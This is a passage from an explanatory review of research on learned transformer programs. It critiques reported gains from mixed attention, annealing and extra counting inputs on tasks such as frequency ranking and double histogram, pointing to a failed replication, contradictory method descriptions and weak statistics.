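| yes | no | no | 73.61 | 920 |
| no | yes | no | 77.34 | 896 |
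| no | no | yes | 76.26 | 1,028 |
| no | no | no | 76.44 | 1,334 |

Averaged over the other settings, mixed attention raises accuracy by about 3.4 points and position information by about 1.3, while the new annealing rule lowers it by about 0.2. The annealing rule was meant to improve the search, but used alone it lowers accuracy by almost three points. Each row is a single score, and the original architecture's scores on this task range from about 73% to 83% across studies, so most differences in the table are too small to interpret. The effect on program length is more consistent, since every combination cuts at least 300 lines.

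When Lee and colleagues implemented all three changes themselves, mean token accuracy on frequency ranking was 64.98%, compared with 81.78% for ordinary training. The best of the five modified runs (68.91%) was 12 points below the worst ordinary run.

The two groups may not have trained the same model. The 2025 paper describes the annealing rule in two incompatible ways. In the formula, α rises from 0 to 1 as the temperature falls, but an appendix fixes α at 1 above τ₁ and at 0 below τ₂. A model that followed both would start with sparsemax, jump to softmax at τ₁, move gradually back to sparsemax, and switch to softmax again below τ₂. The list of training settings also omits τ₁ and τ₂, so anyone repeating the work has to choose their values.

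Other differences could also matter. Lai-Dang and colleagues list 10,000 training examples per task and searched models with two or three layers and four or eight heads, while Lee and colleagues used 16,200 examples and four layers with 16 heads. Lee and colleagues also scored the model after making every choice discrete. If the 2025 scores come from a network whose heads were still mixing two kinds of attention, they would be closer to scores taken before that step.

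None of this shows which result is right. But there is little reason to believe that the changes help on frequency ranking, because the published gain is 4.4 points over a weak baseline and the one independent attempt to reproduce it failed by a wide margin.

### Extra counting inputs

Menon and Beloglazov, both at Princeton, gave the model more information about counts. Their paper appears to be a course project without outside review. It lists no date, journal or conference, but its references include web pages accessed on 11 May 2025. In the acknowledgements, they thank three professors for "learning opportunities".

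Their first module, PrefixSumCounts, tells each position how often every symbol has occurred so far. For position t and symbol k, the new input is

P(t, k) = the number of positions i < t that hold symbol k

In the input [0,1,1,2], the count of earlier 1s is 0 at the first 1 and 1 at the second. A count of 0 for a token's own symbol therefore means that the symbol is appearing for the first time, which is useful for double histogram and frequency ranking. The second module computes five fixed statistics, such as a token's total count and whether it occurs only once, and learns which of them to pass on.

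The headline result is 98.1% against 50.9% on double histogram with a vocabulary and length of 16. The abstract gives this as an example of what the two modules achieve together, but the table of results attributes it to PrefixSumCounts alone:

| Double histogram | Neither | PrefixSumCounts | Five statistics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary 8, length 8 | 99.88 | 97.02 | 97.76 | 82.17 |
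| Vocabulary 8, length 16 | 64.48 | 55.56 | 55.23 | 87.78 |
| Vocabulary 16, length 16 | 50.89 | 98.14 | 54.41 | 65.64 |

PrefixSumCounts helps by 47 points at the largest size but hurts by 9 at the middle one. Using both modules is best at the middle size and worst at the smallest. No sensible explanation of what the modules do would predict this pattern. Menon and Beloglazov used only one seed, and results vary more between seeds on double histogram than on any other task. In the 2023 search, the original architecture, with no added module, scored 97.39% at the largest size.

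They also report that their improved model matches or beats the baseline in 13 of 15 settings, but the improved score in each setting is the best of three variants. If the modules made no difference and all four runs varied only by chance, the best of three would beat the baseline three times out of four, and 13 or more wins out of 15 would happen about 24% of the time.

The scores are probably token accuracies, although the paper calls them exact-match sequence accuracies. Its unmodified program scores 41.83% on reversal at the largest size, almost the same as the Delft students' token accuracy of 42.06%. A program that gets more than half of its tokens wrong could hardly reverse 42% of long strings without a mistake.

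On frequency ranking, where marking first appearances should help most with ties, PrefixSumCounts raised accuracy by 2.6 points on short inputs, 0.2 at the middle size and 3.1 at the largest. The program still gets only 57.13% of tokens right at the largest size.
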